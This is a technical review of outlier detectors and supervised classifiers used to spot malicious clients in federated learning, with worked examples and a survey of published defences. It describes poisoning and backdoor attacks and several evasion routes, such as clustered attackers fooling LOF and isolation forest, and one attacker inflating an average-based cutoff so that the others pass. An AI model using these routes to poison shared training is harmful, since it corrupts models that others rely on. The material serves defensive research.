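A support vector machine (SVM) normally learns a boundary between two labelled classes. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) extended the method to unlabelled data. This one-class SVM draws a boundary around the region where most of the data lie, and clients outside it count as outliers.

It measures how similar two clients are with a kernel, usually

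$$K(x, y) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - y \rVert^2}$$

Identical clients have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how fast it falls. One can think of the kernel as placing every client $x_i$ at a point $\Phi(x_i)$ in a space with many more dimensions, where a flat surface can do the work of a curved boundary. The SVM looks for the surface that separates the clients from the origin by the largest margin, while allowing some clients on the wrong side:

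$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho} \; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i - \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \Phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

In this expression, $w$ sets the direction of the surface, $\rho$ is the level a client has to reach to count as normal, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which client $i$ falls short. (These are not the weights of the federated model.) The solution scores a client by its weighted similarity to the training clients:

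$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K(x_i, x) - \rho$$

A negative score means that the client is an outlier. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and none can exceed $1/(\nu n)$.

The parameter $\nu$ limits how many training clients can fall outside the boundary. Each client outside has the maximum weight $1/(\nu n)$, and the weights add up to 1, so at most $\nu n$ clients can be outside. With 100 clients and $\nu = 0.1$, the maximum weight is 0.1 and the boundary leaves out at most ten. If $\nu$ is too low, the boundary has to enclose some of the malicious clients, and if it is too high, the boundary excludes honest ones.

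The choice of $\gamma$ matters just as much. If it is very large, each client resembles only itself, and if it is very small, all clients look alike. According to scikit-learn's guide, there is no exact formula or algorithm for setting it.

The one-class SVM was meant for novelty detection, where all the training examples are normal. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) called their earlier conference paper *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. If the training data contain outliers, they help shape the boundary. The scikit-learn documentation therefore warns that the method is sensitive to outliers and "does not perform very well for outlier detection" unless the user tunes $\nu$ carefully. In Mapakshi and colleagues' experiment, it nevertheless had the highest accuracy of the four detectors, with parameters they chose by a search.

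### Isolation forest

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) measures how easy it is to separate a client from all the others, while the other detectors in this group model what normal clients look like.

The method builds a tree by picking a feature at random, then picking a random value between the lowest and highest values of that feature, and dividing the clients into those below the value and those above it. It repeats this within each group until every client is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. An unusual client tends to be alone after few splits. The number of splits between the top of the tree and client $x$ is its path length $h(x)$, and a forest averages this over many trees. The usual score is

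$$s(x, n) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)} \qquad c(n) = 2H_{n-1} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where $E[h(x)]$ is the average path length, $n$ is the number of clients in each tree and $H_{n-1}$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(n-1)$. The term $c(n)$ is the average path length to expect in a random tree of that size. A client with exactly this path length scores 0.5, and a score close to 1 suggests an outlier.

In the example with eight clients, a random split on loss has a $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%, chance of falling in the empty range between 0.4 and 0.9. For F1, the chance of falling in the empty range between 0.4 and 0.7 is $0.3/0.6$, or 50%. More than half of the trees therefore separate the malicious clients from the honest ones at the first split. In these trees, further splits isolate one of the three malicious clients after two splits in total and the other two after three. Their average path length is 2.67,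 compared with about 3.57 for the honest clients. Since $c(8) = 3.44$, the corresponding scores are about 0.58 and 0.49. A single malicious client isolated by the first split would have scored 0.82.

The main parameters of an isolation forest are the number of trees and the number of clients sampled for each tree. Weka's *IsolationForest* defaults to 100 trees and 256 data points per tree. Small samples can break up a cluster of outliers, because only a few of its members appear in any one tree. With 100 clients, a sample size of 256 cannot have this effect, so the server would have to choose a smaller one.

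Scaling causes fewer problems for isolation forest than for the other detectors. If one client has a loss of 1000, the first split on loss will almost certainly isolate it. Later splits use the range of the remaining clients, so they can again distinguish losses between 0.4 and 0.9.

Random feature selection is a disadvantage when an attack affects only one class. Relabelling one digit as another mainly changes five of the 31 features: recall and F1 for the source digit, precision and F1 for the target digit, and the loss. scikit-learn limits the depth of each tree to $\log_2 n$, rounded up, which is seven splits for 100 clients. The chance that a path of seven splits uses none of these five features is $(26/31)^7$, or about 29%, so many of the trees that contribute to a malicious client's score contain no information about the attack.

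### Local outlier factor

One group of honest clients may have very similar metrics, while another has more varied data and more varied metrics. A distance that is suspicious in the first group is then normal in the second. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues designed the local outlier factor (*LOF*, 2000) for such cases. It compares the density of points around a client with the density around its neighbours.

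The main parameter is the number of neighbours, $k$. The $k$-distance of a client is the distance to its $k$th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from client $p$ to client $o$ is

$$\text{reach}_k(p, o) = \max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\; d(p, o)\}$$

so if $p$ is very close to $o$, the method uses $o$'s $k$-distance instead of the actual distance. Breunig and colleagues did this to smooth out random variation among close neighbours. The local reachability density of $p$ is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its neighbours $N_k(p)$, and the local outlier factor is the neighbours' average density divided by $p$'s own:

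$$\text{lrd}_k(p) = \left(\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \text{reach}_k(p, o)\right)^{-1} \qquad \text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}$$

A factor near 1 means that a client's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', while a factor of 3 means that the neighbours' are on average three times as dense as the client's.

In the example, with $k = 2$, M1's nearest neighbours are M2, at a distance of 0.100, and M3, at 0.112. M2 and M3 are also 0.112 apart, so all three clients have a $k$-distance of 0.112, and all the reachability distances between them are 0.112. Each client therefore has a density of $1/0.112 = 8.9$. The ratio is exactly 1, so the malicious clients look normal.

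With $k = 3$, each malicious client needs one more neighbour, and the nearest candidate is H5. M1's reachability distances to M2, M3 and H5 are now 0.671, 0.680 and 0.583, because M2 and M3 have large $k$-distances of their own. The average is 0.645 and the density is 1.55. M2 and M3 have the same density, while H5 has a density of 5.31. So

$$\text{LOF}_3(M1) = \frac{(1.55 + 1.55 + 5.31)/3}{1.55} = 1.81$$

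| Client | LOF with $k = 2$ | LOF with $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| H1, H2, H4, H5 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| H3 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| M1, M2, M3 | 1.00 | 1.81 |

At $k = 2$, four of the five honest clients have a higher factor than the malicious ones. One extra neighbour reverses the order.

### When 25 of 100 clients run the same attack

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the setting that Mapakshi and colleagues studied, where a quarter of the clients are malicious. If 25 attackers have similar metrics, each has 24 others close by. With 20 neighbours, a setting that works well in general according to the scikit-learn documentation, all of an attacker's nearest neighbours are other attackers, so its local outlier factor is about 1.

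Increasing $k$ to 25 helps less than one might expect. Let $r$ be the distance between the attackers and the honest clients, divided by the typical reachability distance among honest clients. For a tight cluster of $m$ attackers and $k \ge m$, the factor is roughly

$$\text{LOF} \approx \frac{(m - 1) + (k - m + 1)\,r}{k}$$

because $m - 1$ neighbours have the attacker's own density and the rest have a density $r$ times as high. With 25 attackers and $r = 5$, the factor is $(24 + 5)/25 = 1.16$ for $k = 25$ and $(24 + 55)/35 = 2.26$ for $k = 35$. scikit-learn's guide recommends more neighbours when outliers exceed 10% of the data and uses 35 in its example, which would also work here.

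Breunig and colleagues observed this effect in data with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. The points in the smallest cluster were strong outliers for values of $k$ between 10 and 35. Those in the cluster of 35 became outliers only at $k = 45$, not at 36, because their nearest neighbours outside the cluster were the points in the cluster of 10. Honest clients with rare data could have a similar effect. If 20 of them lay between 25 attackers and the other honest clients, and the server had chosen $k = 35$, each attacker's 35 nearest neighbours would all be attackers or rare-data clients. Breunig and colleagues suggest calculating the factor for a range of values of $k$ and using each point's highest result. The top of that range should be the largest number of similar points the user is willing to treat as outliers.

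Isolation forest also becomes less effective when attackers cluster. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024) describes the approach as relying on anomalies being few and different from normal instances, and clustered attackers are different but not few. If the first split isolates a single attacker among 100 clients, that attacker scores 0.92. If the first split instead separates a group of 25 attackers from the honest clients, isolating each attacker takes another 5.6 splits on average, and their score drops to 0.58. The 75 honest clients average 0.48, and those with somewhat unusual metrics can easily score above 0.58.

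Pelletier (2024) proved in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that isolation forest is effective at detecting geometrically isolated points. A point in a tight cluster is not geometrically isolated. SCiForest, an extension of isolation forest, was introduced in 2010 to handle clustered anomalies, among other cases (Wikipedia, *Isolation forest*).

With $\nu = 1$, the one-class SVM weights all clients equally, so it scores each client by its total similarity to all clients, including itself. If the 25 attackers are practically identical and have nothing in common with the honest clients, each has a total of 25. An honest client whose average similarity to the other 74 is 0.3 has a total of $1 + 74 \times 0.3 = 23.2$. The attackers therefore count as more normal, even though honest clients outnumber them three to one. This happens whenever the honest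 clients' average similarity is below $24/74$, or about 0.32. Smaller values of $\nu$ give unequal weights and complicate the calculation, but the attackers still raise one another's scores.

Robust covariance might seem safe, because 75 honest clients are more than enough to fill a subset of 66. With two features it usually is safe. With 31 features it can fail badly if the attackers' metrics vary much less than the honest clients'. The determinant multiplies together the variances in 31 independent directions. Replacing 25 honest clients in the subset with 25 identical attackers increases the variance in one direction, towards the attackers, but reduces it in all the others. If the remaining 41 honest clients are typical, the determinant changes by a factor of

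$$\left(\frac{41}{66}\right)^{31}\left(1 + \frac{25}{66}D^2\right)$$

where $D$ is the attackers' Mahalanobis distance from the honest clients. The first part is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. To make the whole expression larger than 1, so that the honest subset wins, the attackers would have to be about 2,600 standard deviations away. At any smaller distance, the tightest subset includes all 25 attackers, and the 34 clients left outside it are honest.

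Identical attackers are an extreme but plausible case, because clients that move every label up by one and learn the rule perfectly all have a precision, recall and F1 of 0 for every class on clean data. If the attackers' metrics vary as much as the honest clients' do, the reduction in the other directions disappears and the detector can find the honest subset.

Rank scaling makes clustered attackers even harder to detect. Suppose the attackers have the 25 highest losses and the 25 lowest F1 scores. After rank scaling, they fill a square with sides of about 0.25, while the honest clients fill one with sides of about 0.75. The squares touch at a corner, which removes the gap between the groups. If the clients are spread evenly within each square, the attackers are in the densest part of the data, with $25/0.25^2 = 400$ clients per unit of area compared with $75/0.75^2 \approx 133$ for the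 honest clients.

### Choosing the contamination rate

Even a detector that scores every malicious client as more abnormal than every honest one needs a threshold to decide which clients to flag. In scikit-learn, the user can set this threshold through the contamination rate, the expected share of outliers. With 100 clients and a rate of 0.10, the detector flags the ten with the most abnormal scores. If 25 clients are malicious, it misses at least 15, so its detection rate cannot exceed 40%.

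The table gives the best possible outcome for several rates, assuming a perfect ranking.

| Contamination rate | Clients flagged | Highest possible detection rate, 25 attackers | Honest clients flagged, 25 attackers | Honest clients flagged, no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 20% | 0 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 100% | 0 | 25 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 100% | 15 | 40 |

A rate of 0.25 is ideal for an experiment in which exactly a quarter of the clients are malicious. In a real system, nobody knows the share of malicious clients, and it can change from round to round. If attackers are active in only three of ten rounds, a fixed rate of 0.25 still removes 25 of 100 clients in each of the other seven, which discards 175 honest contributions.

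The number of attackers also varies when the server selects clients at random. *FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) simulated 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and selected half of the clients in each round. A round includes five attackers on average, but often three or seven. A detector with a contamination rate of 0.20 would still flag five clients in every round.

A detector with a fixed contamination rate must flag that share of clients, so a poor ranking can make it flag honest ones. In the example with eight clients, three of them malicious, the correct rate is 3/8. But at $k = 2$, four honest clients have the highest local outlier factors, so the detector flags three of them and none of the attackers. The detection rate is 0% and the false-positive rate is 60%.

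A fixed cutoff for the score avoids this. It can flag no clients in a clean round and 25 in a bad one. With a cutoff of 1.5, the local outlier factor flags nobody in the example at $k = 2$ and exactly the three malicious clients at $k = 3$. For robust covariance, a cutoff can be derived from statistical theory. If honest metrics are Gaussian and the server has plenty of data, only 2.5% of honest clients will have a $d^2$ above 7.4 with two features, or above 48.2 with 31. But precision and recall cannot exceed 1, and in a well-trained model they cluster just below it, so they are not Gaussian and the real false-positive rate may be much higher than 2.5%.

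The server can also correct the detector's mistakes afterwards. Ding and colleagues divide the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group using the connectivity-based outlier factor, a relative of the local outlier factor that measures distances along chains of neighbours. They apply it to the clients' model weights instead of their metrics, and they expect mistakes in both groups. To limit the harm from attackers in the trusted group, the server reverses the sign of a client's change to any weight where that change lies far outside the range between the quartiles. It then averages the trusted updates and readmits a limited number of untrusted clients, choosing those whose updates are closest in direction to that average.

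A server that flags clients by their metrics could add the same readmission step, since it needs the updates for training anyway. However, the reliability of the average depends on who is in the trusted group. If a local outlier factor with too few neighbours leaves 25 attackers in that group, their updates affect which honest clients the server readmits.

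## What labels of honest and malicious clients change

Local outlier factor and isolation forest score clients without labels, but someone still has to choose the number of neighbours or the contamination rate. A researcher who picks the value that catches the most known attackers has used labels to tune the detector.

### Where labels enter

| What the labels do | Labels the server needs | Framing |
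|---|---|---|
| Fit a classifier | Honest and malicious clients | Supervised detection |
| Select the training examples | Honest clients only | Novelty detection |
| Set parameters or a cutoff | Some honest and malicious clients | An unsupervised algorithm tuned with supervision |
| Score the finished detector | None in deployment | Unsupervised detection |

The one-class SVM suits every row except the top one. When it was fitted to a mixed round with $\nu = 1$ for unsupervised detection, it rated 25 practically identical attackers as more normal than 75 honest clients with a similarity of 0.3 to one another.

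If the server knows which 75 clients are honest, it can fit the SVM to them alone, which is called novelty detection. An attacker with a similarity of 0.001 to each of them then has a total similarity of $75 \times 0.001 = 0.075$, while a new honest client with a similarity of 0.3 to each has a total of $75 \times 0.3 = 22.5$, so the two groups are easy to separate.

The server could also keep the mixed data and use labels to choose $\gamma$, the parameter that sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Halving $\gamma$ replaces every similarity with its square root, so 0.3 becomes 0.55 and 0.001 becomes 0.03. The attackers then correctly have the lower total, about 27 compared with about 42 for the honest clients. Without labels, the server would have had no basis for choosing this value of $\gamma$ over another. Mapakshi and colleagues set their detectors' parameters by a search, so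 whether the detectors count as unsupervised depends on what the search optimised.

Labels can also be used to set a cutoff. In *Sibai*, Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2025) compared their detector with FLTrust, a defence that gives suspicious clients a low weight but does not flag them. To calculate an F1 score for FLTrust, they had to turn its weights into flags. *Supplementary Material for Sibai* counts a client as flagged if its weight is below 0.09, because obviously malicious models had received 0.08 or less. The supplement acknowledges that another cutoff would have given FLTrust a different F1 score.

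Tuning and scoring on the same clients makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose five of 20 clients are malicious and a useless detector flags five clients at random. It catches at least three attackers about 7% of the time. If a researcher tries 50 independent settings, the best one has a 98% chance of catching at least three. A real detector's settings give overlapping results, which reduces the effect, but the researcher should still tune on one set of clients and score on another.

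### A sharper boundary for known attacks

Suppose a detector uses 20 metrics per client, the precision and recall for each of ten digits. Among honest clients, each metric varies independently around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A weak attack lowers only the recall for the digit 4, to 0.82 on average.

A classifier trained on many labelled examples of this attack will use only recall for fours. With a cutoff of 0.86, halfway between the two averages, it catches 91% of the attackers and flags 9% of the honest clients.

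A novelty detector is trained only on honest clients, so it has to monitor all 20 metrics. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 9%, it needs a stricter cutoff for each metric, about 0.822. With that cutoff, it catches only 57% of the attackers.

If the attack switches from fours to sevens, the classifier does no better than chance:

| Detector | Honest clients flagged | Attackers on fours flagged | Attackers on sevens flagged |
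|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the attack on fours | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| Novelty detector | 9% | 57% | 57% |

The server does not need many labels to gain this advantage. With four labelled attackers, their average recall for fours would be about 0.82 with a standard error of 0.015, more than five standard errors below the honest average. The most extreme of the other 19 averages would typically be about two standard errors from its honest value, so recall for fours would stand out. But more examples of the same attack would not help the server detect the attack on sevens. The server could simulate attacks on every digit and train the classifier on all of them, but the classifier would then have to monitor all 20 metrics again and would lose most of its advantage.

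Labels also make the detector less dependent on an honest majority. Once a classifier has a fixed boundary, it can classify each client separately, and its output for one client does not change if 60 of the other 99 are malicious. An unsupervised detector has to infer normal behavior from the clients themselves, and one that treats the majority as normal can work only while malicious clients are a minority. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) introduced an unsupervised method, MUD-HoG, which applies distance and similarity measures to the history of each client's gradients. According to the paper, it can detect a mixture of attackers on non-IID data even when they make up close to half of the clients.

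### Where a server could get labels

A server in a real deployment has no list of which clients are malicious, so it has to get its labels from somewhere other than the round it is checking.

The server can also get labels by simulating clients and poisoning some of them. These labels are certain, but they cover only the attacks the designer thought of. The simulated clients also have to resemble the real ones, which usually requires suitable public data. For a detector based on metric vectors, the stage of training matters too, because a recall of 0.6 may be normal in round 2 and suspicious in round 50.

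For novelty detection, the server needs only honest examples. It can produce these by training models on public data, or use contributions from earlier rounds. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, trained their detector on model weights that the server stored before detection began. They do not explain how the server would ensure these weights came from honest clients. If attackers were already active, the detector may learn to treat their models as normal.

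Past incidents are the most realistic source of labels, but they only include attackers that were caught. Suppose a server has records of 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and an earlier detector caught 40 of the attackers, mostly those that sent crude poisoned updates. If the server labels the other 960 clients honest, 60 of those labels are wrong. A classifier trained on these records would learn to let through the attackers that the detector missed.

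### Detectors trained on honest models

The detectors that Li and colleagues built in 2019 and 2020 use model weights, not metrics. Both are autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input into a short list of numbers and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on honest models should reconstruct other honest models well and poisoned ones badly. The reconstruction error serves as the outlier score:

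$$\text{Err}(w) = \lVert w - \tilde{w} \rVert^2$$

where $w$ is the input and $\tilde{w}$ the reconstruction.

The 2019 version takes 3,000 weights at random from one layer of each client's model. The server can use the error to set the client's share of the average instead of removing the client:

$$A_k = \frac{1 + \text{Err}(w^k)}{1 + \min_j \text{Err}(w^j)} \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-L}}$$

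Here $A_k$ is the client's anomaly score, $n_k$ its number of examples and $\alpha_k$ its share. Li and colleagues set $L = 2$, so a client with a score of 3 counts one ninth as much as an equally large client with a score of 1. They tested the method on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each writer is a client. Each round had 20 clients, 30% of them malicious. When attackers reversed the signs of their weights, the global model's accuracy was at least 10% higher than with the geometric median, the best of the robust aggregation rules they tried. They did not report detection rates.

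Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a probability distribution instead of a single point. To get honest examples, they trained the same kind of model centrally on the test portion of each data set and recorded its weights after every step. The test portion is about the best public data a server could have, because it comes from the same collection as the clients' data. They describe the approach as suitable for unsupervised and semi-supervised settings, but they trained the autoencoder only on honest examples, which makes it novelty detection.

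In each round, the server removes every client whose reconstruction error is above the average for that round. The experiments used 100 clients per round, 20 to 50 of them malicious, and non-IID data. The detector's F1 scores were:

| Attack | MNIST | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversed signs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

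These scores are high, but F1 combines missed attackers and false alarms into one number. The FEMNIST backdoor test had 30 attackers, so a score of 0.87 could mean that the detector caught all 30 and flagged 9 honest clients, or that it caught 23 and flagged no honest clients.

Even in a round without attackers, some honest clients will always have an error above the average, which is the cutoff, so the server will remove them. Li and colleagues found that removing them barely reduced the global model's accuracy. They also argue that attackers cannot learn the cutoff in advance, because the server sets it only after all the updates have arrived. But an attacker can raise the cutoff without knowing it, which lets other attackers through. Suppose 70 honest clients have an error of 1 and 30 attackers have an error of 10. The average is 3.7 and the server removes all the attackers. If one attacker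 raises its error to 1,000, the average becomes 13.6 and the other 29 get through.

DeepSA, from *Federated Learning with Unreliable Clients* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2021), also works on model weights, comparing each client's current model with its models from previous rounds. The server trains a neural network before federated learning starts, on normal models from clients or public data. Ma and colleagues describe this as a one-class setting. A network trained only on examples labelled "normal" can minimise an ordinary classification loss by calling everything normal, and Ma and colleagues do not explain how their training prevents this.

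The unreliable clients in these tests multiplied the weights by a factor and added random noise. With a factor of 0.8, the detector caught every unreliable model once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.22. It caught fewer when the noise was weaker or when more clients were unreliable. The tests used only IID data, in which honest models resemble one another most closely.

On MNIST, with clients that reversed their weights in 10% to 40% of rounds, the global model reached an accuracy of 0.81 with DeepSA and 0.71 with Krum, compared with 0.88 when all clients were reliable. DeepSA thus recovered part of the lost accuracy, but Ma and colleagues do not say how much of the remaining gap came from missed attackers and how much from losing the training data behind the removed models.

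### Detectors trained on simulated attackers

Sibai is a classifier that uses both honest and malicious examples. Its inputs are compressed sections of a client's model weights and their distances from the global model. Two identical networks each turn a model into a list of 512 numbers. A small third network then uses the distance between the two lists to estimate the probability that one of the models is malicious.

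The training of the twin networks uses groups of three models. A global model $g$ serves as the reference, alongside an honest client's model $h$ and a malicious client's model $m$. The usual loss for such a triplet is

$$\max\{0,\; d(g, h) - d(g, m) + c\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two lists and $c$ is a margin. The loss is zero once the malicious model is farther from the global model than the honest one is, by at least $c$.

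Götz and colleagues obtained their labels by simulating 520 federations, each with 11 honest and 9 malicious clients. The attacks were random label flipping and four kinds of backdoor. The researchers dropped malicious models whose backdoor worked less than 45% of the time, which left 4,145 of the 4,680 malicious models. Weak models are hard to learn from, and they argue in the supplement that such models are unlikely to plant a backdoor in the global model. That is reasonable for a single round, but an attacker working slowly over many rounds could rely on such weak updates.

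Training took almost 24 hours, and checking 20 clients then took about five seconds. In tests with moderately non-IID data, Sibai detected every attacker except one that used a semantic backdoor, which is triggered by an ordinary feature of the image such as a striped background. It flagged no honest clients. The tests used new federations with the same five attack types as the training data.

In *Layer-Wise Weight Statistics for Node Classification and Defense*, Berns, Akai and colleagues (2025) tried simpler classifiers on summary statistics of the weights. They had ten clients train DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each of the model's six main layers, they calculated eight statistics, including the mean, the standard deviation and the number of weights more than one standard deviation from the mean. They simulated ten normal runs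 and ten in which one client had the wrong label on 10% of its reviews.

Five standard classifiers reached accuracies of 0.93 to 0.98 with these 48 statistics and 0.69 to 0.82 with raw weights. The raw weights were a weak baseline because only one weight was used from each layer.

Berns and colleagues gave all the weights from a run the same label, normal or anomalous, although nine of the ten clients in an anomalous run were honest. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing. That would be only four of the 20 runs, but the test set apparently had 39 rows, because the raw-weight accuracies correspond to 27, 29 and 32 correct answers out of 39. Rows from the same run therefore probably appeared in both the training and the test data, and a classifier could score well by recognising the run a row came from, without being able to identify a malicious client.

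Waffle, introduced in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (Licciardi, Leo and Carbone, 2026), works before federated learning starts, on a summary of each client's data. Each client calculates the main directions in which its images vary and adds them up, weighted by the amount of variation in each. It then applies either a Fourier transform or a wavelet scattering transform to the result, and both measure how much fine and coarse detail it contains. With wavelets, the client sends the server only 16 numbers.

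The server trains a small neural network on simulated clients made from public images. Half of these clients are honest, and the rest have images with added noise or blur. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so both should change the summary. The public images can show different classes from the real clients' images, as long as they have similar textures and edges.

The wavelet version rarely flagged honest clients, but it missed many malicious ones. The last column of the table, calculated from the precision and detection rate, shows the share of malicious clients among those left after the server removes flagged clients.

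| Data set | Malicious before | Precision | Detection rate | Malicious after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 40% | 96% | 58% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 98% | 93% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 93% | 75% | 15% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 100% | 49% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 84% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 100% | 68% | 74% |

Licciardi and colleagues emphasise the perfect precision with 90% malicious clients. This shows that a trained classifier can work without an honest majority, unlike the four outlier detectors. But high precision is easy to achieve when only ten of 100 clients are honest, and in all three cases most of the remaining clients were still malicious.

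The Fourier version did badly on CIFAR-100. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, it had a precision of 40.5% and a detection rate of 89.7%, so it flagged about 36 malicious clients and 53 of the 60 honest ones. The global model's accuracy was 11.6%, compared with 16.4% when the server removed nobody. The attacks did little damage, since accuracy without any malicious clients was 17.0%.

Waffle cannot detect label flipping because each client calculates its 16-number summary from its images alone. A client that relabels every 3 as a 4 sends the same numbers it would with correct labels. The summary is also self-reported, so a client could calculate it from clean images and train on noisy ones.

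### Attacks that were not in the training data

The direct way to test whether a supervised detector works on new attacks is to leave one attack type out of training, test on that type, and repeat for each of the others. With Sibai's five attack types, this would take five training runs of about a day each. The tests in Sibai's supplement instead vary the strength of the attacks.

In these tests, the attackers poison their models but try to keep them close to normal by one of two distance measures. A parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how much effort they put into staying close. Sibai's training data included such adaptive attackers only with $\alpha = 0.3$ and with 40% or 50% of their data poisoned. When attackers poisoned 50% of their data, Sibai caught all nine in every test, for values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, so it can handle levels of adaptation that it was not trained on.

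It did worse when adaptive attackers poisoned a smaller share of their data, missing three of nine attackers in the worst case. All but one of the missed attackers were backdoor attackers that had poisoned only 4% to 16% of their data, a combination absent from training. This absence may not explain the misses, since poisoning less data also makes an attack weaker and harder to detect. According to *Supplementary Material for Sibai*, the missed attackers planted no effective backdoor, although in one test the global model's accuracy fell by 9.27%.

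Licciardi and colleagues tested Waffle on an attack that sets half of each image's pixels to zero in small random blocks. The training procedure they describe includes only noise and blur, and they do not say whether they retrained the detector for this test. They call detection "almost perfect" but give no detection rate. On CIFAR-10, the global model's accuracy was 49.8% with the wavelet version of Waffle, 48.7% without a detector, and 50.3% without malicious clients.

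They also report that Waffle did better under this attack than the variational autoencoder of Li and colleagues, with 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 47.0%. This comparison is doubtful because its figures for Waffle and plain FedAvg are identical, on all three data sets, to those they give elsewhere for training without the block attack. The 49.6% also conflicts with their other figure of 49.8% for the same attack.

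Novelty detectors train only on honest examples, so every attack is new to them. The F1 scores of 0.87 to 1.00 that Li and colleagues reported in 2020 therefore measure detection of unseen attacks. They are some evidence that a server doesn't need malicious examples if it has very good honest ones. The lowest scores were for backdoors on FEMNIST and Sentiment140, where the clients changed their models only slightly.

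A detector may also face attackers who change their methods during training, or clients that switch between honest and malicious behaviour. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* leaves both cases to future work. In either case, a client's past behaviour is a poor guide to its current behaviour, whether the server uses it as a source of labels or as a history for comparison.

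## The MNIST experiment with class-wise client metrics

Mapakshi and colleagues simulated all the clients and made a quarter of them malicious, so they had a label for every client. They used the labels to fit and compare the four outlier detectors. Then they repeated the attacks with the best detector running and measured how well the shared model recognised handwritten digits. The work began as Mapakshi's master's project at San Jose State University, *An Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), and also appeared in 2025 as a chapter in a Springer book on AI and cybersecurity.

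### Eight models and ten rounds

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The experiment used Flower and eight types of model. The last column of the table gives the global model's accuracy when no client is malicious.

| Model | How it classifies an image | Clients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logistic regression (MLR) | Scores each digit with a weighted sum of the pixels | 100 | 0.8683 |
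| Support vector classifier (SVC) | Draws linear boundaries between the digits | 100 | 0.8997 |
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | Passes the pixels through three fully connected layers | 100 | 0.9459 |
| Convolutional neural network (CNN) | Slides small filters across the image | 100 | 0.9449 |
| Recurrent neural network (RNN) | Reads the image as a sequence of 28 rows | 50 | 0.9198 |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | Does the same, with gates that help it remember earlier rows | 50 | 0.9720 |
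| Random forest | Combines many decision trees | 50 | 0.7770 |
| XGBoost | Adds decision trees that correct earlier ones | 50 | 0.8525 |

The server averaged the weights of the first six models with FedAvg. Decision trees have no comparable weights, so for the last two it used bagging, which combines the clients' trees into one ensemble.

Each run lasted ten rounds. In the FULL scenario, the malicious clients attacked in every round. In MID they attacked only in the middle three rounds (30%), and in END only in the last three. They trained honestly in the other rounds.

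### Poisoning with generated images

Two of the three attacks were label flipping and the model-poisoning attack MPAF. The third used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. With a conditional GAN, the user can choose the class of image the generator makes.

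For this attack, each client holds images of only seven of the ten digits. A malicious client generates images of the three digits it lacks and labels them as digits it has. A client with the digits 0 to 6, for example, might generate sevens and label them as ones.

A client that has no images of sevens can still learn to generate them, because the global model has been trained by clients that do. PoisonGAN, a tool tested in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024), exploits this by starting its discriminator from the global model. In that test, malicious clients used generated images to enlarge their data by 10% and then relabelled one class as another. With 30% of clients malicious, accuracy on MNIST fell only slightly, from 98.73% to 98.04% on IID data and from 98.39% to 97.44% on non-IID data.

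An earlier attack in *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) also gave generated images a false label, but did so to steal information. The attacker generated images of a class that only the victim had and fed them into the shared training under another label. This fooled the victim into releasing more information about the class.

A metric vector may not separate GAN attackers well from honest clients, because an honest client that trains on only seven digits will probably also show a fall in recall for the other three on a complete test set.

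### How accurate the detectors were

To build the detectors, Mapakshi and colleagues ran the federated training with known attackers and recorded every client's metric vector. They chose each detector's settings by grid search, which tries each combination in a list and keeps the best.

They report only the accuracy of each detector. The other columns of the table apply that accuracy to a hypothetical group of 100 clients, 25 of them malicious. The detection rate is calculated as if every error were a missed attacker, and the false-positive rate as if every error were a flagged honest client.

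| Detector | Accuracy | Errors per 100 clients | Lowest possible detection rate | Highest possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.9700 | 3.0 | 88% | 4% |
| Isolation forest | 0.8877 | 11.2 | 55% | 15% |
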